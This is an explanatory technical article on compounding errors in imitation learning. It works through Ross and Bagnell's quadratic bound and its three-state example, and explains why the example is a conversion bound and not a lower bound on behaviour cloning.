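# Ross and Bagnell's lower-bound example for imitation learning, and which learners it covers

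## Learning from demonstrations and two ways to measure failure

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from recordings of a person, or another program, that already does the task well. It suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, most adults can keep a car on a road, but hardly any could write a formula that grades each turn of the wheel. Around 1990, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described ALVINN, a small neural network that could steer a converted Chevy van from camera images after about five minutes of training on a person's driving. Robots still learn this way, and so do language models. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) list distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs, as one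 use of imitation learning.

A learner that copies a demonstrator imperfectly makes occasional mistakes, and over a long task one mistake can lead to another. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the standard bound on the resulting loss, which grows with the square of the task's length. Whether this quadratic growth is specific to certain policies or applies to learning from demonstrations in general depends on what one measures.

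### Episodes, policies and the performance gap

For example, a controller might steer a car along a straight road by making 100 decisions. Each time, it reads the car's position (the state) and chooses left, straight or right (the action). The car then moves to a new position, which depends partly on chance because of wind and bumps. Each step on the road gives a reward of 1, and each step off it gives 0.

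The general version is an episodic decision problem, or episodic Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward between 0 and 1 for each step, and a horizon $H$, the number of decisions in one episode. (Ross and Bagnell write $T$ for the horizon, but $H$ is now more common.) A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state, possibly with some randomness. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in that episode.

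The value $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward over an episode. If $\pi^*$ is the expert, the policy that produced the demonstrations, and $\hat\pi$ is what the learner ends up with, the performance gap is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi).$$

An expert who always stays on the road earns 100. A learner that always leaves the road after step 60 and never returns earns 60, so its gap is 40. With rewards between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed $H$. The expert need not be the best possible driver, so a lucky learner can have a negative gap. The learner has to match the expert's score without ever seeing the rewards.

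Comparisons between results need to account for the scale of the rewards. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, longer episodes can earn more in total, so some of the gap's growth with $H$ only reflects this larger scale. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore use a separate symbol, $R$, for the maximum total reward in an episode. In the driving example $R = H = 100$, but in a task that gives a reward of 1 only for a correct final answer, $R = 1$ however long the episode runs.

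### Behaviour cloning and its two error rates

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It trains a policy to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation, such as steering left at a particular position, just as one would train a classifier to label photographs. Language models learn by the same method. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) points out that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

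Two different numbers go by the name of "error" here. The empirical error is the share of steps in the recordings at which the policy picks a different action from the expert's. The supervised error, $\varepsilon$, is the same share on fresh trajectories that the expert might have produced but the learner has not seen. For an expert who never randomises,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \Pr\big[\hat\pi \text{ and } \pi^* \text{ pick different actions at } s_t\big],$$

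where $s_t$ is the state that the expert reaches at step $t$. (For experts who do randomise, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, replace the chance of disagreement with a distance between the two distributions over actions.)

Empirical error and supervised error can differ. Suppose the expert meets a pothole in one episode out of 50, and the learner has 20 recordings. The chance that none of them contains the pothole is $0.98^{20}$, about two in three. In that case, a policy that copies every recorded action has an empirical error of zero but no recorded action to copy at the pothole, so its supervised error may be above zero. This is the problem of generalising from a sample, and more data solves it. For a learner that memorises the expert's action at every recorded state, Rajaraman and colleagues show that the expected $\varepsilon$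 is at most of the order of $|S|/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of expert trajectories. In practice, engineers estimate $\varepsilon$ by testing on recordings kept out of training.

### Why a small supervised error is not enough

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a learner that passed this test but still failed at its task, which was to steer a car in a video game from screenshots. A linear predictor could match the human driver's steering, its error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data, and there was plenty of training data. The car still left the road three or four times a lap, and adding more recordings did not help.

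The average in $\varepsilon$ is over states that the *expert* reaches, but the learner's score depends on states that the *learner* reaches, which are determined by its own actions. A photo classifier that mislabels one picture still gets the same next picture, whereas a controller that steers wrongly gets a view from nearer the verge, which a good driver rarely sees. If the expert never reaches a state, that state has no weight in $\varepsilon$, so the policy's actions there don't affect its supervised error.

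Pomerleau saw the difficulty in ALVINN. A person who drives down the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back to the middle. To correct for this, he shifted and rotated each camera image in software to create 14 extra views, as if the van were in the wrong place, and worked out how the driver should have steered in each one.

The harm a wrong turn does depends on the road, even when the supervised error is the same. If deep ruts pull the car back to the centre, a wrong turn may do no harm. For example, a policy might err with probability 0.001 at each step of a 100-step episode. If each error loses one step's reward, the expected loss is 0.1. If the first error puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the episode, the expected loss is about 4.9. Doubling the episode to 200 steps doubles the first loss to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to about 18.8, because there are twice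 as many chances to err and each error that puts the car in the ditch wastes about twice as many steps.

### What can a policy lose, and what must a learner risk?

Suppose a stranger hands over a finished policy together with its supervised error and asks how large its gap could be. Nothing in the question concerns data or training. An answer is a conversion bound: a statement of how large the performance gap can be for a policy with supervised error $\varepsilon$, wherever the policy came from. The bound of Ross and Bagnell, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is

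$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le H^2\varepsilon.$$

For the policy above, with $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound allows a gap of up to 10. Ross and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that there are problems on which *a* policy with error $\varepsilon$ loses an amount that grows quadratically. Showing this takes only one problem and one bad policy, without a training method that would produce the policy. The three-state example does this.

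Now suppose the stranger hands over $N$ expert trajectories instead and asks how well any algorithm could do with them. Here $\varepsilon$ depends on the algorithm instead of being given, and a sensible algorithm may never output the bad policy that made the conversion bound tight. The answer will be a formula in $N$, $H$ and the size of the problem, and its proof has to cover every possible algorithm. This is a universal lower bound: for every learning algorithm with the stated information, there is a problem on which its gap is at least a stated size. An algorithm-specific lower bound proves only that one named method, say behaviour cloning with a particular loss function, must do badly on some problem, and it leaves open whether a different method would do well there.

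The decision problem is like an exam paper, the algorithm is like the student who takes it, and the policy is like the student's completed answer sheet.

- *There exists an answer sheet with a single slip that earns half marks.* This is a fact about the marking scheme, perhaps because later answers build on earlier ones. It corresponds to a tight conversion bound. Possibly no student would ever hand in that sheet.
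- *There exists a paper on which Maria does badly.* This is an algorithm-specific lower bound, and Maria's classmates may find the same paper easy.
- *For every student there exists a paper on which that student does badly.* This is a universal lower bound. The paper may be a different one for each student.

The order of "for every" and "there exists" matters in the last of these. Reversing it would give "there exists a paper on which every student does badly", a far stronger claim that is false in imitation learning. For any fixed problem, some algorithm ignores its data and always outputs that problem's expert policy, like a student who has memorized one answer key. Its gap is zero on that problem, though it is useless on others. So in a universal lower bound, the algorithm is fixed first and the hard problem is then chosen for it.

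Bagnell writes that, because an early error may compound, "the best we can hope for" is on the order of $H^2\varepsilon$ mistakes. That is right as a guarantee for a policy about which we know only $\varepsilon$, but the conversion bound does not establish it as a limit on what learners can achieve. Foster and colleagues later separated "algorithm-dependent" lower bounds from "information-theoretic" ones, which apply to every learner. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) say in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that the classical work supplies only the algorithm-dependent kind.

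The words "with the stated information" also matter. An offline learner has only its $N$ recordings. An interactive learner can act for itself and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, as DAgger does. Rajaraman and colleagues also consider a learner that knows the transition probabilities, so it can work out where each action leads. A lower bound for offline learners does not automatically apply to learners with more information. However, a lower bound for learners that have the same recordings plus extra information also applies to offline learners, since a learner can always ignore the extra information.

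### Which policies the learner may choose from

A learner picks its policy from some class $\Pi$, such as all linear predictors or all settings of the weights in a given neural network. Two properties of that class change the results substantially.

One difference between learners is whether their policies are stationary. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step. A non-stationary policy has a separate rule for each of the $H$ steps, so it may steer left at a given position on step 3 and right at the same position on step 70. Twenty recordings of 100 decisions give a stationary policy 2,000 examples for its single rule, but give a non-stationary policy only 20 examples for each of its 100 rules. The 2,000 examples are less informative than 2,000 independent ones would be, because successive moments of a drive are so similar. With 50 positions, three actions and 100 steps, there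 are $3^{50}$ stationary policies that never randomise and $3^{5000}$ non-stationary ones.

Theorists use both stationary and non-stationary policies. Rajaraman and colleagues use non-stationary ones, and a universal lower bound that relies on hiding the expert's rule separately at each step may not hold when the learner knows that the same rule applies at every step. Foster and colleagues describe a middle ground they call parameter sharing, in which a network can take the step number into account but uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns at one step carries over to others. They say that virtually all empirical work on imitation learning does this.

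The other property is whether the class contains the expert's policy. The setting is called realisable if it does and misspecified if it does not. Suppose the human driver pulls over to the verge during the last ten steps, wherever the car is. No stationary rule that sees only the car's position can reproduce this, so the setting is misspecified for a learner restricted to such rules, and the learner will still sometimes disagree with the expert however many recordings it gets. The setting is probably also misspecified for a small language model that learns from a much larger one.

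Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the realisable case. Bagnell thinks the assumption of realisability is generally far too strict, and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls it impractical. Foster and colleagues adopt it for most of their analysis, arguing that even this case is not fully understood. An experiment can also be designed to guarantee realisability. Zhang and colleagues made their expert by improving a language model with reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate it. The expert and student had the same architecture, so the student's class was certain to contain the expert.

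## Ross and Bagnell's three-state example

Ross and Bagnell asked what guarantee imitation learning can have when engineers treat it as ordinary supervised learning, even though a policy's actions affect which states it visits.

The "reductions" in their title are a standard computer science technique for solving one problem with a solver built for another, with a guarantee on how well the solver's performance carries over. Here the problem is imitation, and the solver is a classifier that predicts the expert's action. Bagnell writes that if the classifier errs at rate $\varepsilon$, one would hope for about $H\varepsilon$ mistakes over $H$ decisions. If that were guaranteed, imitation would be no harder than classification. The plain reduction, which trains the classifier on recordings and then runs it, guarantees only $H^2\varepsilon$.

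Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the learner act during training. They proposed two methods, both of which hand control over gradually from the expert to the learner. In forward training, the expert demonstrates step 1 and a classifier learns a rule for it. The learner then takes step 1 by itself and passes the wheel to the expert, whose choices at step 2 become the training examples for a second rule, and so on. Each rule trains on the distribution of states that it will meet in use, so a later rule can learn to recover from an earlier rule's errors. According to Bagnell, this brings the error back down to $H\varepsilon$, but it takes $H$ separate rules trained one after another, which is impractical for a long drive. The other method, SMILe, trains a mixture of policies. As Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, describes it, the mixture at first always follows the expert, and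 each round of training blends in a newly trained policy. Ross and Bagnell tested their approach on two video games, with a human expert for the racing game Super Tux Kart and a near-optimal planning program for Mario Bros. (DAgger followed a year later.)

These methods need an expert who is available throughout training, which can cost much more than a set of recordings. So it matters whether the factor of $H^2$ is real or just comes from a loose proof, and the three-state example shows that it is real.

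### The bound and its proof

Theorem 2.1 of the 2010 paper is the conversion bound from the previous section. For a deterministic expert and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most $H^2\varepsilon$. Rajaraman and colleagues write the bound as $\min\{H, H^2\varepsilon\}$, since no gap can exceed $H$. The theorem therefore gives no tighter limit than $H$ once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/H$, an average of one disagreement per expert episode.

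The proof tracks the error at each step separately. Let $e_t$ be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the expert's at the state the expert reaches at step $t$. The supervised error $\varepsilon$ is the average of these chances over the $H$ steps, so $e_1 + \dots + e_H = H\varepsilon$. Imagine two identical cars, one driven by the expert and the other by the policy. They start in the same place and meet the same wind and bumps as long as their drivers take the same actions.

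1. Until the policy's first mistake, both cars are in the same state and have earned the same reward.
2. If the first mistake comes at step $t$, the policy has disagreed with the expert at a state that the expert also reached at step $t$. The chance of this is at most $e_t$.
3. At that point $H - t + 1$ steps of reward are still to come, counting step $t$ itself. The expert earns at most 1 on each and the policy earns at least 0, so the mistake costs at most $H - t + 1$.
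4. Multiplying the chance by the cost and adding over all the steps gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t\,(H - t + 1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon.$$

With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learner has at most a 10% chance of ever leaving the expert's path, and a cost of at most 100 if it does, which gives the limit of 10.

Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, gets the same sum by counting lost steps instead of first mistakes. The chance that the policy has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$, and if it has, it loses at most 1 unit of reward at that step. When these bounds are added over all $H$ steps, $e_1$ appears $H$ times, $e_2$ appears $H - 1$ times, and so on.

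The proof uses the worst case, in which the policy earns nothing more after its first mistake. A number measured only on the expert's states is therefore enough to bound the gap, but the bound can be very pessimistic for a policy that recovers well.

The middle expression in the proof shows how much the timing of the mistakes matters. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ as before, the $e_t$ always add up to 0.1. If all the error falls on the last step, the gap is at most 0.1. If it is spread evenly, the gap is at most 5.05. (The policy that ended up in a ditch in the previous section had evenly spread errors and lost about 4.9.) The limit reaches 10 only if all the error falls on the first step. So the gap can come close to $H^2\varepsilon$ only in a problem where the policy makes its mistakes at the very start and never recovers from them.

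### Building the example

The textbook form of the example has three states and two actions. Janson (2024) teaches it to Harvard students in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*. We can picture the example as a drive that starts at a fork, $s_0$. Turning (action $a_1$) leads to the main road, $s_1$, and going straight (action $a_2$) leads to a side road, $s_2$. Each step on the main road earns a reward of 1, while the fork and the side road earn nothing.

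The expert turns at the fork and then goes straight along the main road for the rest of the episode, so its states are $s_0, s_1, s_1, \dots$ and its total reward is $H - 1$. The expert would turn on the side road, but it never reaches it.

The constructed policy nearly always does the same. At the fork it turns with probability $1 - H\varepsilon$ and goes straight with probability $H\varepsilon$. Everywhere else it goes straight, which is correct on the main road but wrong on the side road, where it keeps the car until the episode ends.

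| State | Expert's action | Constructed policy's action | Share of the expert's steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, the fork | turn | turn with probability $1 - H\varepsilon$, otherwise straight | $1/H$ | 0 |
| $s_1$, the main road | straight | straight | $(H-1)/H$ | 1 |
| $s_2$, the side road | turn | straight | 0 | 0 |

The construction works only for $\varepsilon \le 1/H$, because $H\varepsilon$ has to be a probability. The theorem also improves on the trivial bound of $H$ only in this range.

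To find the supervised error, weight the policy's chance of disagreeing in each state by that state's share of the expert's steps:

$$\frac{1}{H}\cdot H\varepsilon \;+\; \frac{H-1}{H}\cdot 0 \;+\; 0\cdot 1 \;=\; \varepsilon.$$

The last term is zero even though the policy is wrong *every time* on the side road, because the expert never goes there.

The gap is just as easy to work out. With probability $1 - H\varepsilon$ the policy reaches the main road and earns $H - 1$, exactly like the expert. With probability $H\varepsilon$ it earns nothing. Hence

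$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; (H-1) - (1 - H\varepsilon)(H-1) \;=\; \varepsilon H(H-1).$$

For $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the policy takes the wrong road in 10% of its drives. The expert earns 99 and the policy earns 89.1 on average, so the gap is 9.9, against a bound of 10. Doubling the horizon to $H = 200$ with the same $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the gap. The policy then takes the wrong road in 20% of its drives and earns 159.2 on average, while the expert earns 199, so the gap is 39.8, against a bound of 40.

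An engineer who tested the 100-step policy on 1,000 fresh expert trajectories would find about 100 disagreements in 100,000 decisions, an agreement rate of 99.9%. Breaking the results down by step would reveal that all of the disagreements are at step 1, where the policy is wrong 10% of the time.

The randomness at the fork makes $\varepsilon$ adjustable. A policy that always goes straight disagrees with the expert once per expert episode, so its supervised error is $1/H$. On a 100-step drive, that error is 0.01, and the policy loses all 99 units of reward.

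Even the small shortfall between 9.9 and 10 depends on how one scores the first step. Sokolov's version uses costs instead of rewards and also assigns a cost to the wrong choice at the fork. The policy's total cost is then $H$ with probability $H\varepsilon$ and zero otherwise, so its expected cost is exactly $H^2\varepsilon$, while the expert's is zero. The constant in Theorem 2.1 therefore can't be lowered either.

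### What changes when the horizon doubles

The two calculations above involve different policies. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.001 while the episode grows from 100 steps to 200, the policy's error at the fork has to rise from 10% to 20%, because the fork is a smaller share of the expert's steps.

Suppose instead that the *same* policy, with its 10% error at the fork, drives for 200 steps. Its loss is now 10% of 199, or 19.9, about twice what it was before. Its supervised error has halved to 0.0005, and the theorem's bound is 20. The bound is as tight as before, but this policy's loss grows only in proportion to $H$. The loss grows quadratically when one compares policies that have the same average error per step at different horizons.

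That comparison is still reasonable, since an engineer with a held-out test set usually knows the average error but not how the errors are distributed. However, the example does not show a single controller's losses growing quadratically as its drives get longer.

The quadratic growth can also occur when the errors are not all at the first step. Vodrahalli gives an example, which he calls contrived, in which a player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 each round and presses one of two buttons. In the first round, the correct button is the one in the picture. After that, the correct button is the same as the previous correct one if the picture shows 0, and the other one if it shows 1. A player who makes one mistake and then applies this rule to their own last press will keep pressing the wrong button until a second mistake cancels the first.

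Sokolov works out the arithmetic for a program with the same structure, one that labels a sequence item by item and relies on its own previous label each time. If the program slips with probability $\varepsilon$ at each item, the chance that its label is wrong after $t$ items is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^t\big),$$

which is close to $\varepsilon t$ when $\varepsilon t$ is small. Adding this up over a sequence of $H$ items gives about $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon H^2$ wrong labels. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the exact totals are about 4.7 for 100 items and 17.7 for 200. The slips here are equally likely at every step, and a second slip can even undo the first, yet the growth is still nearly quadratic, at around half of what the theorem allows. For much longer sequences the growth levels off, because the program tends towards being wrong half of the time.

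### Why the bound cannot be improved in general

The three-state problem rules out any conversion bound of the form $f(H)\,\varepsilon$ in which $f(H)$ is smaller than $H(H-1)$. For example, when $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a bound of $10H\varepsilon$ would limit the gap to 1, but the constructed policy has a gap of 9.9.

The exact claim is about a ratio. For each horizon there is a decision problem with rewards between 0 and 1, an expert, and a policy $\hat\pi$ with supervised error $\varepsilon > 0$ for which

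$$\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)}{\varepsilon} \;=\; H(H-1).$$

By Theorem 2.1, this ratio is at most $H^2$, so its largest possible value is of order $H^2$. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in a footnote in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, express Ross and Bagnell's result as the existence of a decision problem on which the worst-case ratio of the gap to the supervised error is at least of order $H^2$.

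"In general" means for someone who knows only $H$, $\varepsilon$ and the range of the rewards. Knowing more about the task often allows a tighter bound. For example, *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the theorem to tasks in which the only reward comes at the final step and is either 0 or 1. A first mistake can then lower the total reward by at most 1, however early it comes, so the bound falls to order $H\varepsilon$. If the three-state problem gave a single reward of 1 for being on the main road at the last step, the policy with $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ would have a gap of 0.1 instead of 9.9.

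The gap contains two factors of $H$. One comes from the fraction of the expert's reward that the policy loses, which in the constructed example is $H\varepsilon$, or 10% in the 100-step drive and 20% in the 200-step drive. The other comes from the larger total reward of a longer drive. If rewards were rescaled to total at most 1 per drive, the gap would grow linearly in $H$ for fixed $\varepsilon$.

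Knowing how long the effects of a mistake last can help too. Janson proves the theorem by a different route, which makes this easier to see. He uses the performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning, which writes the gap as a sum over the states that the expert visits:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} A_t^{\hat\pi}\big(s_t, \pi^*(s_t)\big)\right].$$

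The advantage $A_t^{\hat\pi}$ measures how much more reward the policy would get from state $s_t$ onwards if it took the expert's action once and chose its own actions after that. The advantage is zero where the policy would certainly have taken the expert's action anyway, and at most $H$ where it would have taken a different one. The policy disagrees with the expert $H\varepsilon$ times on average, so the gap is again at most $H^2\varepsilon$.

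Suppose that a single different action can affect the policy's rewards for at most $k$ steps, perhaps because ruts in the road bring the car back to the centre. Each disagreement then reduces the total reward by at most $k$, and the gap is at most $kH\varepsilon$. With $k = 5$, $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 0.5 instead of 10. Bagnell similarly recommends in a side note that the horizon in the bound be read as an *effective* horizon, such as how long any one mistake can propagate, rather than the actual number of decisions. In the three-state problem the wrong turn affects every remaining step, so the effective horizon is as long as the episode.

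### No data enter the argument

Ross and Bagnell directly specified the policy that goes wrong at the fork, without drawing $N$ trajectories, choosing a loss function or running an algorithm. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues note that the sample size $N$ does not appear in the reduction.

Lecture versions of the example tend to fill this gap with an assumption. Janson's slide introduces the policy with the words "Assume SL returns the policy", where SL stands for supervised learning. Sokolov computes the supervised error, finds that it equals $\varepsilon$, and concludes that behaviour cloning could have found this policy. In a weak sense this is right, since a test that looked only at the average error would accept it. But in every recording the expert turns at the fork, so the data give a learner no reason to go straight there 10% of the time. (Behaviour cloning that copies what it has seen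 makes no such error after even one demonstration.)

Rajaraman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the example "applies only for supervised learning", and in 2021 that it shows the $H^2$ relationship to be "not improvable" for behaviour cloning. Both phrases suggest a lower bound for a specific algorithm. The footnote about the worst-case ratio is more accurate, because the example shows what can happen to a policy with a given error. To prove a bound for a specific algorithm, one would also have to show that the algorithm outputs the bad policy, or one like it, when it trains on the expert's data.

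Experts can miss this distinction. The main result of Rajaraman and colleagues' first paper, accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, was a universal lower bound of order $|S|H^2/N$ for learners with $N$ trajectories. In the published reviews, one reviewer found this "not surprising" because the quadratic upper bounds for supervised learning were already known to be tight.

The tightness of Theorem 2.1 does not imply the new result, although the reviewer's reaction is understandable as a guess about the answer, since both results contain $H^2$. Deriving the new result would also require showing that every algorithm has a supervised error of order $|S|/N$ on some problem, and that on the same problem those errors are about as harmful as they can be. The three-state problem can't establish the first part, because the expert visits the same two states in every episode and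 a single recording shows what it does in both.

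## Behaviour cloning on the same example with one demonstration

In Remark 6.3 of the preprint of their 2020 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning has a performance gap of exactly 0 on the three-state example when given a single expert trajectory. They don't prove this, but the proof takes only a few lines.

### The proof

Rajaraman and colleagues define behaviour cloning as a set of policies rather than a single one. A deterministic policy belongs to the set if it takes the expert's action at every state and step that appears in the recordings $D$:

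$$\Pi_{\text{mimic}}(D) = \big\{\pi : \pi_t(s) = \pi^*_t(s) \text{ whenever some recording in } D \text{ is at state } s \text{ at step } t\big\}.$$

The policy may do anything elsewhere. Suppose $D$ contains one recording, in which the expert turns at the fork and then goes straight along the main road. We then let any policy in the set drive.

1. Every drive starts at the fork. The recording contains the expert's action there at step 1, which is to turn, so the policy turns.
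2. Turning at the fork always leads to the main road. At step 2 the policy is therefore in the same state as the expert was at step 2, and it goes straight, as the expert did.
3. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The same state leads to the same action, which leads to the same next state.

The policy follows the expert's path, earns $H - 1$ as the expert does, and has a gap of zero. It never reaches the side road, the only place where the demonstration gives it no action to copy.

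With three states and 100 steps there are 300 combinations of state and step, and the recording fixes the action in 100 of them. In each of the other 200, a policy can take either of two actions, so the set contains $2^{200}$ policies, or about $10^{60}$. All of them have a gap of zero, including one that goes straight on the side road at every step, as Ross and Bagnell's constructed policy does.

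The argument also works with more than three states. In a maze with a million rooms, a fixed entrance and doors that each always lead to the same room, a learner can match a deterministic expert's score from one recording of the expert. The learner could even ignore its surroundings and replay the recorded actions in order.

### Why behaviour cloning does not return the erring policy

The constructed policy wrongly goes straight on the side road and sometimes at the fork. Behaviour cloning may also go straight on the side road, but the first recording rules out the mistake at the fork. Going straight on the side road does no harm unless the policy also chooses wrongly at the fork.

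With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the constructed policy goes straight at the fork 10% of the time. Its expected empirical error on any recording is 0.001, while a policy that copies the recording has an empirical error of zero. A learner that minimises empirical error will therefore prefer the copy. So will one that maximises likelihood, the probability that the policy would have chosen the recorded actions. For the copy this probability is 1, but for the constructed policy it is 0.9 with one recording, 0.12 with 20 and 0.005 with 50. (Likelihood cannot separate the $2^{200}$ copying policies from one another, because, as Rajaraman and colleagues note, it doesn't depend on what a policy does at states missing from the data.)

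For the same reason, the example gives no lower bound in terms of $N$. With no recordings, a learner might guess wrongly at the fork and lose all 99 units of reward. With one or more recordings, the loss is zero. The supervised error $\varepsilon$ is then zero as well, so $H^2\varepsilon$ is zero and the conversion bound also proves that the loss is zero.

General guarantees for behaviour cloning require far more demonstrations. The constants in the *Supplement for “Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning”* imply that the cloned policy's expected supervised error is at most $\tfrac{4}{9}|S|/N$ for $|S|$ states and $N$ demonstrations. Multiplying this by $H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps, bounds the expected gap. With three states and 100 steps, this bound guarantees an expected gap of at most 1 only after about 13,300 demonstrations. The guarantee has to hold on every three-state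 problem, including those where chance decides which states the expert visits.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the expert never randomises, that every drive starts in the same place and responds to each action in the same way, that the policy class includes a policy that copies the recording, and that training finds such a policy.

Suppose no policy in the class can copy the recording, perhaps because the camera image looks the same at the fork and on the main road. The best-fitting policy that never randomises then goes straight everywhere. It disagrees with only one recorded action in 100 but misses the turn on every drive, and more recordings do not help.

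There is some experimental evidence that this matters in practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports tests of imitation in partially observable tasks, where the learner's observations do not reveal the full state. The loss from behaviour cloning depended strongly on the horizon, even after the researchers normalised it by the horizon and by the error in predicting actions. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with a class that did contain the expert, had found little dependence. The researchers suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than a shortage of data. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from comparing two separate sets of experiments.

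Training can also fail to fit data that the class could copy. For example, an engineer might stop training as soon as average agreement with the recordings reaches 99.9%. The constructed policy meets that standard, so training could stop there. A learner might also deliberately avoid extreme probabilities. Add-one smoothing, a common way to estimate probabilities from small samples, adds one imaginary observation of each action to the real counts. After $N$ recordings in which the expert turned at the fork, a learner using it would still go straight there with probability

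$$\frac{1}{N+2}.$$

After one recording, the learner makes the wrong choice at the fork on one drive in three. After eight recordings it does so on 10% of drives, the same error rate at the fork as the constructed policy. The first recording already shows the correct choice, so all the remaining error comes from the smoothing.

If the expert randomises, one demonstration is no longer enough to determine its policy. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a three-state example in which the expert takes a good road 90% of the time and a bad road 10% of the time. After that, no action can change the road. Each later step has a reward of 1 on the good road and $-1$ on the bad one. Instead of a fixed horizon, the problem uses a discount factor $\gamma$, so each step's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the good road is worth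 99 and the bad road $-99$, so the expert's policy is worth 79.2. The cloned policy in the example takes the good road only 85% of the time and is worth 69.3, which is 9.9 less.

The 85% is again assumed, not computed by running an algorithm on data. A learner that copies the proportions in its recordings would reach 85% if 17 of its 20 recordings took the good road, which has a probability of about 19%. Getting 19 out of 20 is more likely, at about 27%, and the learner would then outscore the expert. The gains and losses cancel over all possible sets of recordings, so the expected gap is zero.

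With one demonstration, the gap between the learner and the expert is still zero on average, but it is no longer guaranteed to be zero for any particular demonstration. Nine times in ten, the demonstration shows the good road, so the learner always takes it and beats the expert by 19.8. One time in ten, it shows the bad road, so the learner always takes that and falls short by 178.2.

The *Supplement for “Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning”* proves a general version of this cancellation for a learner that copies the observed proportions of actions and chooses at random where it has no data. The proof replaces this learner with a simpler policy that has the same expected value. At each state and step, the simpler policy repeats the action from the first recording that reached that state at that step. Each repeated action is a draw from the expert's own distribution, so the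 expected loss comes only from drives that reach a state missing from the recordings.

### Does the bound apply only to supervised learning?

People now often summarise the 2010 example by repeating Rajaraman and colleagues' remark that it applies only to supervised learning. This summary is too broad in one respect and too narrow in another.

The claim that supervised learners fail on this example is too broad. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, and a version that fits the data has a gap of zero here. The learner with add-one smoothing is also supervised, but it makes mistakes at the fork. Whether a supervised learner fails on this example depends on the algorithm and the data.

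It is too narrow because the constructed policy would have the same gap even if an engineer had written it by hand or an interactive method such as DAgger had somehow produced it.

The phrase is easier to defend as a statement about a method of proof. Suppose a theorist bounds a learner's supervised error, then derives a bound on its performance using nothing else about the policy or the problem. The example shows that this second step cannot give a better factor than order $H^2$. A different analysis of the same learner might do better, as the proof above does.

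In the published version, Rajaraman and colleagues replace the phrase with the accurate statement that "a particular learner policy" has a gap of order $H^2\varepsilon$. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), in its survey of known rates, likewise credits the lower bound of order $H^2/N$ for problems with finitely many states to Rajaraman and colleagues' later construction.

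### A rare second starting point

The number of recordings matters if the starting point is random. Suppose a drive starts at the fork with probability $1 - p$ and at the exit of a car park with probability $p$. At the exit, one of two actions leads to the main road, and the other forfeits all the remaining reward. The learner can't tell them apart from the exit alone, so it has to have seen the expert there to know which to take. The expert always chooses correctly and earns $H - 1$ from either start.

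The learner loses reward only if three things happen:

- none of its $N$ recordings starts at the car park, which has probability $(1-p)^N$;
- its guess is wrong, which has probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$;
- the new drive starts at the car park, which has probability $p$.

The loss is then $H - 1$, so the expected gap is about

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)^N\,(H-1)}{2}.$$

This is approximate because it leaves out the negligible chance that every recording starts at the car park and the learner never sees the fork. For $p = 0.01$, $N = 99$ and $H = 100$, the value is 0.18.

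Hardly any learner has a gap of 0.18, though. Roughly 37% of learners get no recording from the car park, and half of those guess wrongly. Those who guess wrongly lose 99 on one drive in 100, which gives them an average gap of 0.99 per drive. The other learners, about 81%, have a gap of zero.

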